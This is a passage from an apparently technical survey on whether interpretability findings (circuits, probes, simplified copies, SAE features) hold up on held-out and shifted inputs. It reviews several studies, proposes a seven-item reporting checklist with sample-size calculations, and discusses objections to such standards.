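The SVD copy did worse because it kept the strongest features and lost weaker ones that the network needed. One strong feature was whether the depth is odd or even. Suppose brackets are open at depths 1, 2 and 3, and the next token has to close the one at depth 3. Knowing that the depth is odd rules out depth 2 but not depth 1. In a string nested only two deep, the same feature would be enough to find the right bracket. The mistakes fit this explanation, since the copies often attended to a bracket an even number of positions before the right one.

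The network with one-hot attention closely matched the original except on deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. On those strings, the original often attended most to the correct bracket but also spread attention over others. For example, a head might give 40% of its attention to the correct bracket, a round one, and 20% to each of three square ones. The square brackets together get 60%, so the network may wrongly close with a square bracket. With one-hot attention, the round bracket gets 100%. A researcher who studied only the one-hot version would overestimate the original network's accuracy on deeply nested strings.

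Length complicates the comparison between familiar and new structures, because the strings with familiar structures are short. There are 42 ways to arrange five pairs of brackets but almost ten million ways to arrange 15, so long strings hardly ever repeat a structure. The longest string in the familiar set has 30 tokens, while training strings could have hundreds. Friedman and colleagues also drew a fresh sample from the training distribution. Almost all of its structures were new, and the results were nearly identical to those on long strings with new structures. The copies therefore failed even on fresh strings from the training distribution, and only the deeper strings test a real distribution shift.

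### The same test on code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger but still small models, with four layers and four heads per layer, trained to predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time with SVD and counted how often the simplified model agreed with the original when the original was right. Agreement was consistently higher on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP and Go functions. It did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

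The gap depended on what the model was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, which depend mostly on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function. For repeated names, simplifying one attention head cut agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. This head seems to look for an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. This takes more of the head's dimensions in an unfamiliar language than in Java.

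In another task, turning instructions into commands, there was no visible gap when the test used a verb that had appeared only on its own in training, and a small gap when the test required longer outputs. Including unfamiliar inputs in the data for SVD or clustering might close some of these gaps, although the simplification could still drop a weak but important feature.

### Two rules that fit the same data

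In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Wattenberg and colleagues looked in the original network, rather than a copy, for signs of how it would treat new inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of round brackets, using training data that fit two different rules. One rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires correct nesting.

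| String | Equal numbers? | Correctly nested? | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | Yes | Training and familiar test strings |
| `(()` | No | No | Training and familiar test strings |
| `())(` | Yes | No | New test strings only |

All 270 networks got at least 99% of held-out familiar strings right. Of these, 66 accepted all 1,000 new strings, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, and three rejected them all. About a dozen single-layer networks accepted a new string whenever it began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this bracket rule on familiar strings, because they would have wrongly accepted half of those they should reject. A fresh sample of familiar strings therefore could not show which rule a network would apply to the new ones.

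Li and colleagues then examined where each head attends when the network reaches the end of a familiar string. The depth at a position is negative if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, which never happens in a correctly nested string. Some heads consistently give more attention to positions with negative depth than to the rest, or consistently less. The researchers counted a head as depth-tracking if it did so on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

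Networks with a depth-tracking head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. Training settings alone do not explain this. Li and colleagues grouped networks by number of layers and penalty on large weights. In every group of multilayer networks whose behaviour varied widely, the median network without a depth-tracking head scored no higher than the bottom quarter of networks with one.

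This is an association across all the networks, so it doesn't show how often a forecast for one network would be right. A stricter test would be to fix the forecasting rule using some of the networks and apply it to the others, so that networks as well as strings were held out.

### How a pattern can predict what it does not cause

To test whether the networks relied on their attention patterns, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.5% on average, but accuracy on new strings often changed a lot. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24, though noise may partly explain this because accuracy on familiar strings barely changed. Even so, an ablation with almost no effect on familiar strings could be very disruptive on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the ablation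 on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

Whether ablation helped or hurt depended on the kind of head. Some heads always favour positions with negative depth, and ablation made networks with these heads worse at applying the nesting rule. Other heads favour positions with negative depth if the string ends at a negative depth, and positions with non-negative depth otherwise. Ablation made networks with these sign-matching heads better at applying the rule, although the heads were as strongly associated with it as the first kind.

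The string `())(` suggests why. Its depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0, and the −1 is the only evidence that the nesting is wrong. Because the string ends at zero, a sign-matching head gives little attention to the third position and attends mostly to the other three. A head that attended equally to all four would give the third a quarter of its attention. This flaw does no harm on familiar strings, because every string that the network should reject also has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets.

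A network can apply the nesting rule without any special attention pattern. Suppose a head in the first layer assigns +1 to each opening bracket and −1 to each closing bracket, and averages the values up to each position. After `())` the average is −1/3, so the depth is negative. A later head can attend equally to all positions and detect whether the depth was negative at any of them. Such a network may also develop heads whose attention follows depth as a side effect. The representation of depth would then cause both the attention pattern and the network's use of the nesting rule.

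The result for sign-matching heads is limited because Li and colleagues classified those heads by their behaviour on the new strings, whereas a forecast has to use behaviour on familiar strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either kind tended to lower accuracy. A quarter of the heads that matched the sign on familiar strings switched to favouring negative positions on new ones. So only some of the heads that predict the nesting rule work against it.

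### Checking for a known mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success with a causal approach. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a particular prompt correctly. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model is solving the new prompt with the mechanism it uses on familiar ones. For IOI, it works as follows:

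1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find the directions in its activations that encode whether the answer is the first or the second name. Swapping activations along these directions between two prompts should change the answer accordingly.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record its activations along these directions. Suppose its answer is the first name.
3. Insert the recorded activations into runs on several familiar prompts, such as one about Anna and Tom. If the model used its usual mechanism, it should now answer "Anna".
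4. Average the results. If the expected names rarely appear, predict that the answer to the new prompt is wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this with two simpler approaches. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gives its own answer. The other trains a probe on right and wrong answers to familiar prompts, using activations at the prompt's last token.

The study used five tasks and changed each in two ways. One task was IOI. In the others, the model had to judge whether a price falls within a range, name a city's country, answer multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, or follow an instruction not to reveal anything about Harry Potter. Half the answers in each test set were wrong. The table gives AUROCs for six of the ten changes, using the best of four confidence scores and the better of two versions of the simulation.

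| Task and change | Model's accuracy, before → after | Confidence | Probe | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City's country, different language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| MMLU, distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passage | 97% → 96% | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |
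| Harry Potter, reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten changes, and Huang and colleagues report that it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe on the price task scored 0.955 on familiar prompts but lost most of its ability to predict errors when the currency sign changed. Truth and deception probes often show similar losses on new datasets.

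Part of the improvement comes from choosing where to apply the probe. On IOI with Chinese names, an ordinary probe scored 0.806 on the directions found in step 1, compared with 0.607 at the last token.

Simulation also lost less predictive power than confidence did as the change became larger. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues put two examples from a single country before each question about a city. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both had an AUROC of about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and confidence's AUROC fell to 0.739, but simulation's AUROC was still 0.931.

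The method requires a good account of how the model does the task. On MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew only how the model selects among lettered options, not how it answers questions about law or algebra, and the method had no consistent advantage over confidence. On the price task, the simulation scored 0.856 only when it checked the output specifically for a "yes" or "no". A version that compared the first words of the output scored 0.624, no better than confidence. A short program could also work out the right answers for IOI and the price task from the prompt, so the method can be tested on these tasks but isn't necessary for them.

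The check could miss some errors. If the model wrongly encodes "first name" and then answers with the first name, the inserted activations will produce the expected result even though the answer is wrong. The method is best at detecting cases where the usual mechanism has broken down.

### Newer attempts

Two studies from 2026 try to predict which of several networks will do best on unfamiliar data. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* examines networks with similar accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy on unfamiliar data. The geometry of their activations on familiar data consistently predicted this difference, while their accuracy on familiar data did not. Measuring the geometry on training examples worked about as well as measuring it on held-out familiar examples.

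However, when the unfamiliar data were corrupted versions of familiar images, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Any claim that internal measurements help should therefore include a comparison with test accuracy.

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) instead ranks networks by a score computed from circuits found on familiar data. It also proves that any similarity measure based only on activations can fail to distinguish networks with robust circuits from those without them. This is consistent with the results on geometry, because a measure can fail in some cases and still correlate well with performance across the networks that researchers train.

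In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) set up a competition on much harder tasks. Entrants receive a mathematical olympiad problem that a model has solved and predict whether the model will still be right when the problem changes in a specified way. For a geometry problem, mathematicians write a short program that computes the answer from the side lengths, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they need by changing the lengths.

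The organisers planned to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for a hidden test. With at least eight models, that gives about 240 test cases, though they are not independent because each problem appears with several models. The organisers also limit the number of submissions and run them without internet access, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test set. The models in the hidden test also appear in the public validation data, so the competition tests prediction on new problems but not on new kinds of model.

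In preliminary tests on one model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 percentage points) and a method based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time (±10 points). The probe's result comes from its best-performing layer, so 58% may be slightly too high. Entrants may use output probabilities as well as activations, so a winning entry would not necessarily show that understanding the model's mechanisms helped.

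### Prediction and causal explanation

An explanation that predicts a model's behaviour may not identify its cause, and vice versa. Li and colleagues found that attention patterns can predict a rule without causing it. Huang and colleagues found that swapping activations in some early layers reliably changed the model's answer, but the same activations were poor predictors of whether the answer would be right. The model probably computes this early information correctly even when it makes a mistake later.

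Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist. In the philosophy of science, instrumentalists treat theories as tools for making predictions, while realists also want theories to describe what is really there. Which view suits interpretability depends on how researchers plan to use a finding. A developer deciding which of two models to release may only need a reliable warning sign. To repair a model, she has to know what causes the fault, because removing a side effect would leave the fault in place.

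Lee and colleagues give the example of a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine Spanish word for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, the neuron might be responding to either the profession or the gender. Responding to the profession would be a bias worth correcting, while responding to the gender would be harmless. Both explanations fit the data equally well and make different predictions only for sentences about female doctors or men in other jobs.

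Lee and colleagues also rate four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none meets all three standards. They give attention patterns the lowest rating on all three. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the prediction rating is too low, at least for small networks on a simple task.

Causal features may remain reliable predictors for longer than side effects, because a side effect predicts behaviour only as long as it occurs with the cause, and a different training method could separate the two. Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since the features the model used to produce its answer were generally the more reliable predictors after a shift. But Li and colleagues predicted which networks had learned a rule, while Huang and colleagues predicted which answers of a single network were wrong, so neither result shows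 which kind of feature would work better on the other problem.

The suitable test for a claim about prediction is a forecast. Researchers derive the forecast from familiar inputs, fix it before they see results on unfamiliar ones, and compare its accuracy with that of simple alternatives, such as the model's confidence or its score on familiar test inputs. If the claim is about networks in general, researchers also have to hold out some networks, preferably ones trained differently. The test doesn't require ablation, because a forecast can be useful regardless of what causes the behaviour.

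To test a causal claim, researchers should repeat the intervention on unfamiliar inputs. If a head carries out the nesting rule, ablating it should weaken that rule on new strings, and ablating it on familiar strings is a poor substitute. A correct prediction isn't enough either, since sign-matching heads would have passed that test. When a simplified copy or circuit is meant to stand in for the whole network, researchers should compare its answers with the network's on unfamiliar inputs, including those the network gets wrong. Otherwise, a copy that outperforms the original, as one-hot attention did on deep nesting, could be mistaken for a good explanation.

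## What should a study report about held-out inputs?

Every study that derives a finding from a set of inputs should report at least the following:

1. the discovery, selection and evaluation data, with their sizes and any overlap
2. the same score on the discovery data and on fresh inputs, with an interval
3. a test on at least one task variant or distribution shift that the researchers named in advance
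4. the model's own performance on the evaluation inputs
5. the spread of scores as well as the mean
6. the score of a random or simple baseline
7. a claim limited to the inputs tested

All of this fits on half a page. For circuits, the main burden is computing time, since Hanna and colleagues spent longer measuring faithfulness than finding the circuits. Biology has a precedent in MIAME, a standard cited by Lan and colleagues that lists the minimum information biologists must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and reproduce it. Like MIAME, the list above covers what to report and sets no pass mark, so a study with a large transfer gap can meet it in full.

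Researchers should name the variant in advance because they can usually think of many and could report only the best result. If a circuit has a 30% chance of transferring to any given variant, researchers who try ten independent variants have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97% chance of at least one success.

The spread matters because very different findings can have the same mean. Ablating one component might lower the answer gap by 4 on half the prompts and by 0 on the rest, while ablating another lowers it by 2 on every prompt. The mean effect is 2 in both cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests measuring behavioural coverage, the share of inputs on which the effect reaches a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 1, coverage is 50% for the first component and 100% for the second.

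A high score can turn out to be ordinary when compared with a baseline. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the paper that introduces CircuitKIT, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) tested an IOI circuit in Gemma 2 2B. The circuit recovered all of the model's behaviour when they replaced everything outside it with activations from altered prompts. In their baseline test, however, it did only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. Their circuits keep about 70% of a network's components, so even a random selection preserves a lot.

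A study should also claim no more than its method supports. The simplest way to do this is to name the inputs in the sentence that states the claim. For example, "ablating these heads lowers accuracy on two-person IOI sentences" is safer than "these heads perform IOI". In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the method supports, for example because a paper calls its circuit "the" circuit or generalises from a single distribution. The count is rough because it depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes".

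### What the items mean for each kind of finding

| | Geometry measure | SAE feature | Circuit | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to name | The network's training examples, including repeats, and the new inputs | Text that trained the SAE; texts behind the feature's label | Prompts and altered prompts; prompts for choosing the size | Labelled examples; examples for choosing the layer and threshold |
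| Score | Dimensionality or variance ratio | Precision and recall of the label | Faithfulness, or agreement with the model's answers | AUROC, and errors at a fixed threshold |
| Variant or shift | Corrupted images | Another language or subject | New templates, or more people in the sentence | A dataset that separates the property from a suspected confounder |
| Model's own performance | Test loss or accuracy | Error in predicting the next token of the text | Accuracy and average answer gap | Accuracy on the questions behind the labels |
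| Spread | By class | By activation strength and source | By template, with the worst cases | By topic and dataset |
| Baseline | An untrained network | A random direction | Random circuits of equal size | A classifier that reads only the text |

A study should compare geometry measures on training and held-out samples of equal size, because some estimates change with the number of points. It should also say whether it calculated the class centres from the training examples or the held-out ones. For an SAE feature, the score evaluates the feature's label. The SAE's explained variance is a separate result, and a study that relies on both should report both.

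A study of a truth probe should report the model's own accuracy on the held-out questions. If the model answers only 55% of the chemistry questions correctly, the probe may fail on chemistry because the model lacks the information the probe is meant to detect. The probe's threshold should stay where the researchers set it on the original data, since scores can shift on new inputs even when the probe still ranks true statements above false ones.

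### How many examples?

If a finding is right on a share p of n independent examples, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) either side. At 90% accuracy, 200 examples give

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042,

or about ±4 points. Solving for n shows that ±2 points needs 0.09 × (1.96/0.02)² ≈ 865 examples. The number is higher when accuracy is closer to 50%:

| Accuracy | Examples for ±4 points | Examples for ±2 points |
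|---|---|---|
| 50% | 601 | 2,401 |
| 70% | 505 | 2,017 |
| 90% | 217 | 865 |
| 95% | 115 | 457 |

These sizes are for mean scores. Worst cases need the separate calculation given earlier for circuits. For AUROC and faithfulness, researchers can redraw the test examples with replacement a thousand times, recompute the score each time, and report the range of the middle 95% of the results.

The examples must also be independent, but prompts from the same template often aren't. Suppose 200 prompts come from ten new templates, 20 from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times as large, so the 200 prompts give only as much precision as about 42 independent ones, and the interval widens from ±4 to ±9 points. Adding templates would narrow the interval far more than adding prompts per template. When redrawing examples,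 researchers should redraw whole templates.

According to the author checklist in Trott's paper, researchers should state what variation their error bars capture, such as the train/test split or the random initialisation. An interval calculated from test prompts doesn't capture how much the circuit would change if the researchers repeated the discovery process on new prompts.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score of a circuit or a simplified model as an average over one stated distribution of inputs and another of interventions. A study should report both distributions, because changing either one changes the claim. For example, a model may score well when a tenth of its internal variables are swapped between two inputs but poorly when half are.

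For any score between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a sample size that doesn't rely on a normal approximation:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is the half-width and δ the permitted chance of error. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, n is 4,612. That is over five times the 865 above, because the formula allows for the most variable scores possible.

Neither formula is valid if researchers keep checking the interval and stop when it looks good. With five equally spaced checks, an ordinary 95% interval misses the true value at least once about 14% of the time. Asiaee provides intervals that stay valid however often researchers check. The simplest version is wide, at about ±10 points after 865 examples. A second version adapts to how much the scores vary, and in his experiments on small image networks and IOI circuits it needed 10 to 30 times fewer examples.

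His method also lets researchers test likely failures more often without distorting the average. Suppose a risky kind of swap makes up 10% of the stated interventions, and the researchers raise its share to 55% in their tests. They then weight each risky result by 0.10/0.55 ≈ 0.18 and each ordinary result by 0.90/0.45 = 2, which restores the original proportions.

One drawback is that scores must stay between 0 and 1, so Asiaee clips recovery scores to that range. If a circuit recovers 150% of the behaviour on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, the clipped average is 75%, which hides the overshoot. Clipping can also hide a reversal. Seth and colleagues report a circuit for refusing harmful requests that scored −2.61 when they set everything outside it to zero, so the isolated circuit leaned towards complying. Clipping would have changed that score to 0. Agreement with the model's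 answers doesn't need clipping because it is a proportion, which is always between 0 and 1.

### A complete report

The following report is invented, including every number in it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | An IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with 2% of the connections |
| Data | Discovery: 500 sentences. Selection of the circuit's size: 500. Evaluation: 900 fresh sentences and 900 with three people. No sentence is in two sets, but all sets share ten templates and 100 names. Each set has its own altered sentences. |
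| Score: agreement with the full model's answer | Discovery 95.0%; fresh 90.0% ± 2.0 |
| Variant, named before discovery | Three people: 70.0% ± 3.0 |
| Model's own accuracy | Fresh 98%; three people 91% |
| Spread across templates | Fresh 78% to 98%; three people 41% to 93% |
| Baselines | Average of 20 random circuits of equal size: fresh 51%, three people 35%. Circuit rediscovered on 500 other three-person sentences: 86% on the variant |
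| Claim | The circuit gives the model's answer on about 90% of two-person sentences from these ten templates. It does not account for three-person sentences. |

The transfer gap on fresh sentences is 5 points, with an interval of 3 to 7 points. The discovery score for this circuit is known, so only the fresh score contributes sampling error.

Each template has 90 fresh sentences, so its score has a standard error of about 3 points. If the circuit worked equally well on all ten templates, the lowest score would typically be about 85%. The lowest score here is 78%, which is low enough to suggest that the circuit really does worse on that template.

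On three-person sentences, the model is still right 91% of the time, and the rediscovered circuit agrees with the model on 86% of them. A circuit of this kind can therefore handle the variant, and the original circuit is missing something. Reporting a rediscovered circuit is optional.

### Existing proposals

Lan and colleagues call for a public platform where researchers would continuously review one another's experiments and turn good practice into guidelines. They say they aim to start this process, not set specific guidelines, but they do give examples of good practice. They suggest testing on held-out distributions and several prompt templates, running the method on random models, reporting negative cases, and checking that test data haven't leaked into the design of prompts or settings. They don't ask studies to report the same metric on both discovery data and fresh inputs, so a study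 could follow their examples without revealing its transfer gap.

One of their example goals goes further and would require every confirmed claim to pass tests on inputs outside the original distribution. That is too strict for a minimum requirement, because a finding about a circuit that works only on two-person sentences can still be correct for those sentences.

They also describe an imaginary audit of a study that claims to have found the components that make a medical model label a patient's description as urgent. The auditors reproduce the main results on held-out prompts, then notice that the study measured only the probability of "urgent". Suppose restoring a component raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.40 but raises the probability of "not urgent" from 0.30 to 0.45. The component appears to support "urgent", although it has shifted the model slightly toward "not urgent", and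 repeating the same measurement on new inputs would not reveal the mistake.

Seth and colleagues offer the most concrete measure, the generalisation score in their CircuitKIT software. It divides a circuit's faithfulness on a related task by its faithfulness on the original task, and the software marks the result invalid if the original faithfulness is close to zero. One built-in pair of tasks is IOI and a version of IOI with two-sentence contexts. The software can also check whether a model answers enough of a dataset's questions correctly before a circuit search begins.

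A ratio doesn't show how high the scores are, since 0.9 falling to 0.72 and 0.3 falling to 0.24 both give 0.8. The default version is riskier because it divides the raw scores without adjusting for the model's own performance. In Nainani and colleagues' test with "Mary" repeated twice, the circuit's answer gap was 3.174, against 3.119 on ordinary prompts. The default ratio would be 1.02, which looks like perfect transfer, although the model's own gap had fallen by 65%. With the published faithfulness scores, the ratio is 2.586/0.895 ≈ 2.9, which at least shows that something is wrong. Researchers should report both scores and treat the ratio as a supplement. None of the studies in the main text of the CircuitKIT paper reports a generalisation score, so there is little evidence yet of how it behaves in practice.

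*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, lists cherry-picked examples, missing baselines and poor reproducibility among the gaps in current evaluation. It proposes judging findings on five dimensions: whether importance scores match causal effects, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. It mentions held-out inputs only under usefulness, where people use an explanation to predict what a model will do. A circuit could therefore do well on the other four dimensions even if it were tested only on the prompts used to discover it.

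The framework's closest substitute is a score for consistency across paraphrases. For a component's effects s on several wordings of a prompt, it is

1 − Var(s) / mean(s²).

If the effects are 3, 3 and 0, the variance is 2, the mean square is 6 and the score is 0.67. But effects of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 get a perfect score of 1, so a high score doesn't show that the component matters. The survey's six standards for probes include control tasks and stability across data splits, but not a test on a second dataset. A separate table recommends checking probes under different distributions.

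### Which objections justify an exemption?

Lan and colleagues answer the general complaints that standards would come too early, go out of date or stifle new ideas. They expect broad approaches such as circuit discovery to outlast individual techniques, and they want guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision. The seven items should stay useful as techniques change because none prescribes a method. More specific objections need separate answers, and two of them justify a partial exemption.

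**Researchers sometimes claim only that a mechanism exists.** If they report that ablating a head changes the answer to one sentence, they have nothing to hold out, because the network gives the same result every time for the same sentence and ablation. They can skip the fresh sample and the variant if they name the sentence and claim nothing more. This exemption doesn't apply if the claim covers a type of sentence, or if they picked the head from many candidates by its average score, since chance could then explain the result. It also doesn't cover claims that a circuit is the only one producing a behaviour. Evidence that a circuit produces a behaviour leaves open whether other circuits do too, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

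**Some domains can be checked in full.** A mathematical group with 120 elements has 120 × 120 = 14,400 products, and researchers can test an explanation of a small network on every one. They then need no interval or separate fresh sample. They should still report which products trained the network, which they used to develop the explanation, and where the explanation fails. Checking every input doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Lan and colleagues and *Understanding AI from the Inside* both cite networks that learn group operations as an example of conflicting findings. Two teams published competing accounts of these networks, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

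**Studies of memorisation also need held-out inputs.** They have to measure the network's training examples, but to show that a pattern comes from memorisation, researchers must also compare memorised examples with similar ones the network never saw. If they build a detector for memorised passages, they need to test it on memorised passages they didn't use to build it.

**The model may use a different mechanism on the held-out inputs.** If so, the failure to transfer is a finding about the model and worth publishing. The original claim still holds if it was limited to the original kind of input. Researchers who expect a different mechanism can say so in advance, and a failure to transfer would then match their prediction.

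Test results become less reliable as researchers keep revising a finding against the same test set. Asiaee's intervals allow repeated checks of one finding as new examples arrive, but they don't cover a researcher who keeps revising a circuit to suit the same 200 prompts. If she fixes 20 candidate circuits before the test, she can divide the permitted error probability by 20, which makes the interval from Asiaee's sample-size formula about 35% wider. If she designs a new circuit after seeing the scores, she needs new prompts, which are easy to produce with a template generator. If she is using a fixed benchmark, she should report how many versions she has tested on it, though a private test set offers better protection.

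**People outside the laboratory that trained a language model often don't know what it was trained on.** Studies of most circuits and probes can list the model's training data as "unknown", because the researchers chose the discovery and selection data themselves. That isn't enough for a claim that geometry differs between training examples and new inputs. To support that claim, researchers should use a model with public training data, or take their new inputs from text written after the model's training ended and check it for copied older passages. A similar problem arises with a public SAE if its developers haven't disclosed the training text, and recent text is again the safest choice.
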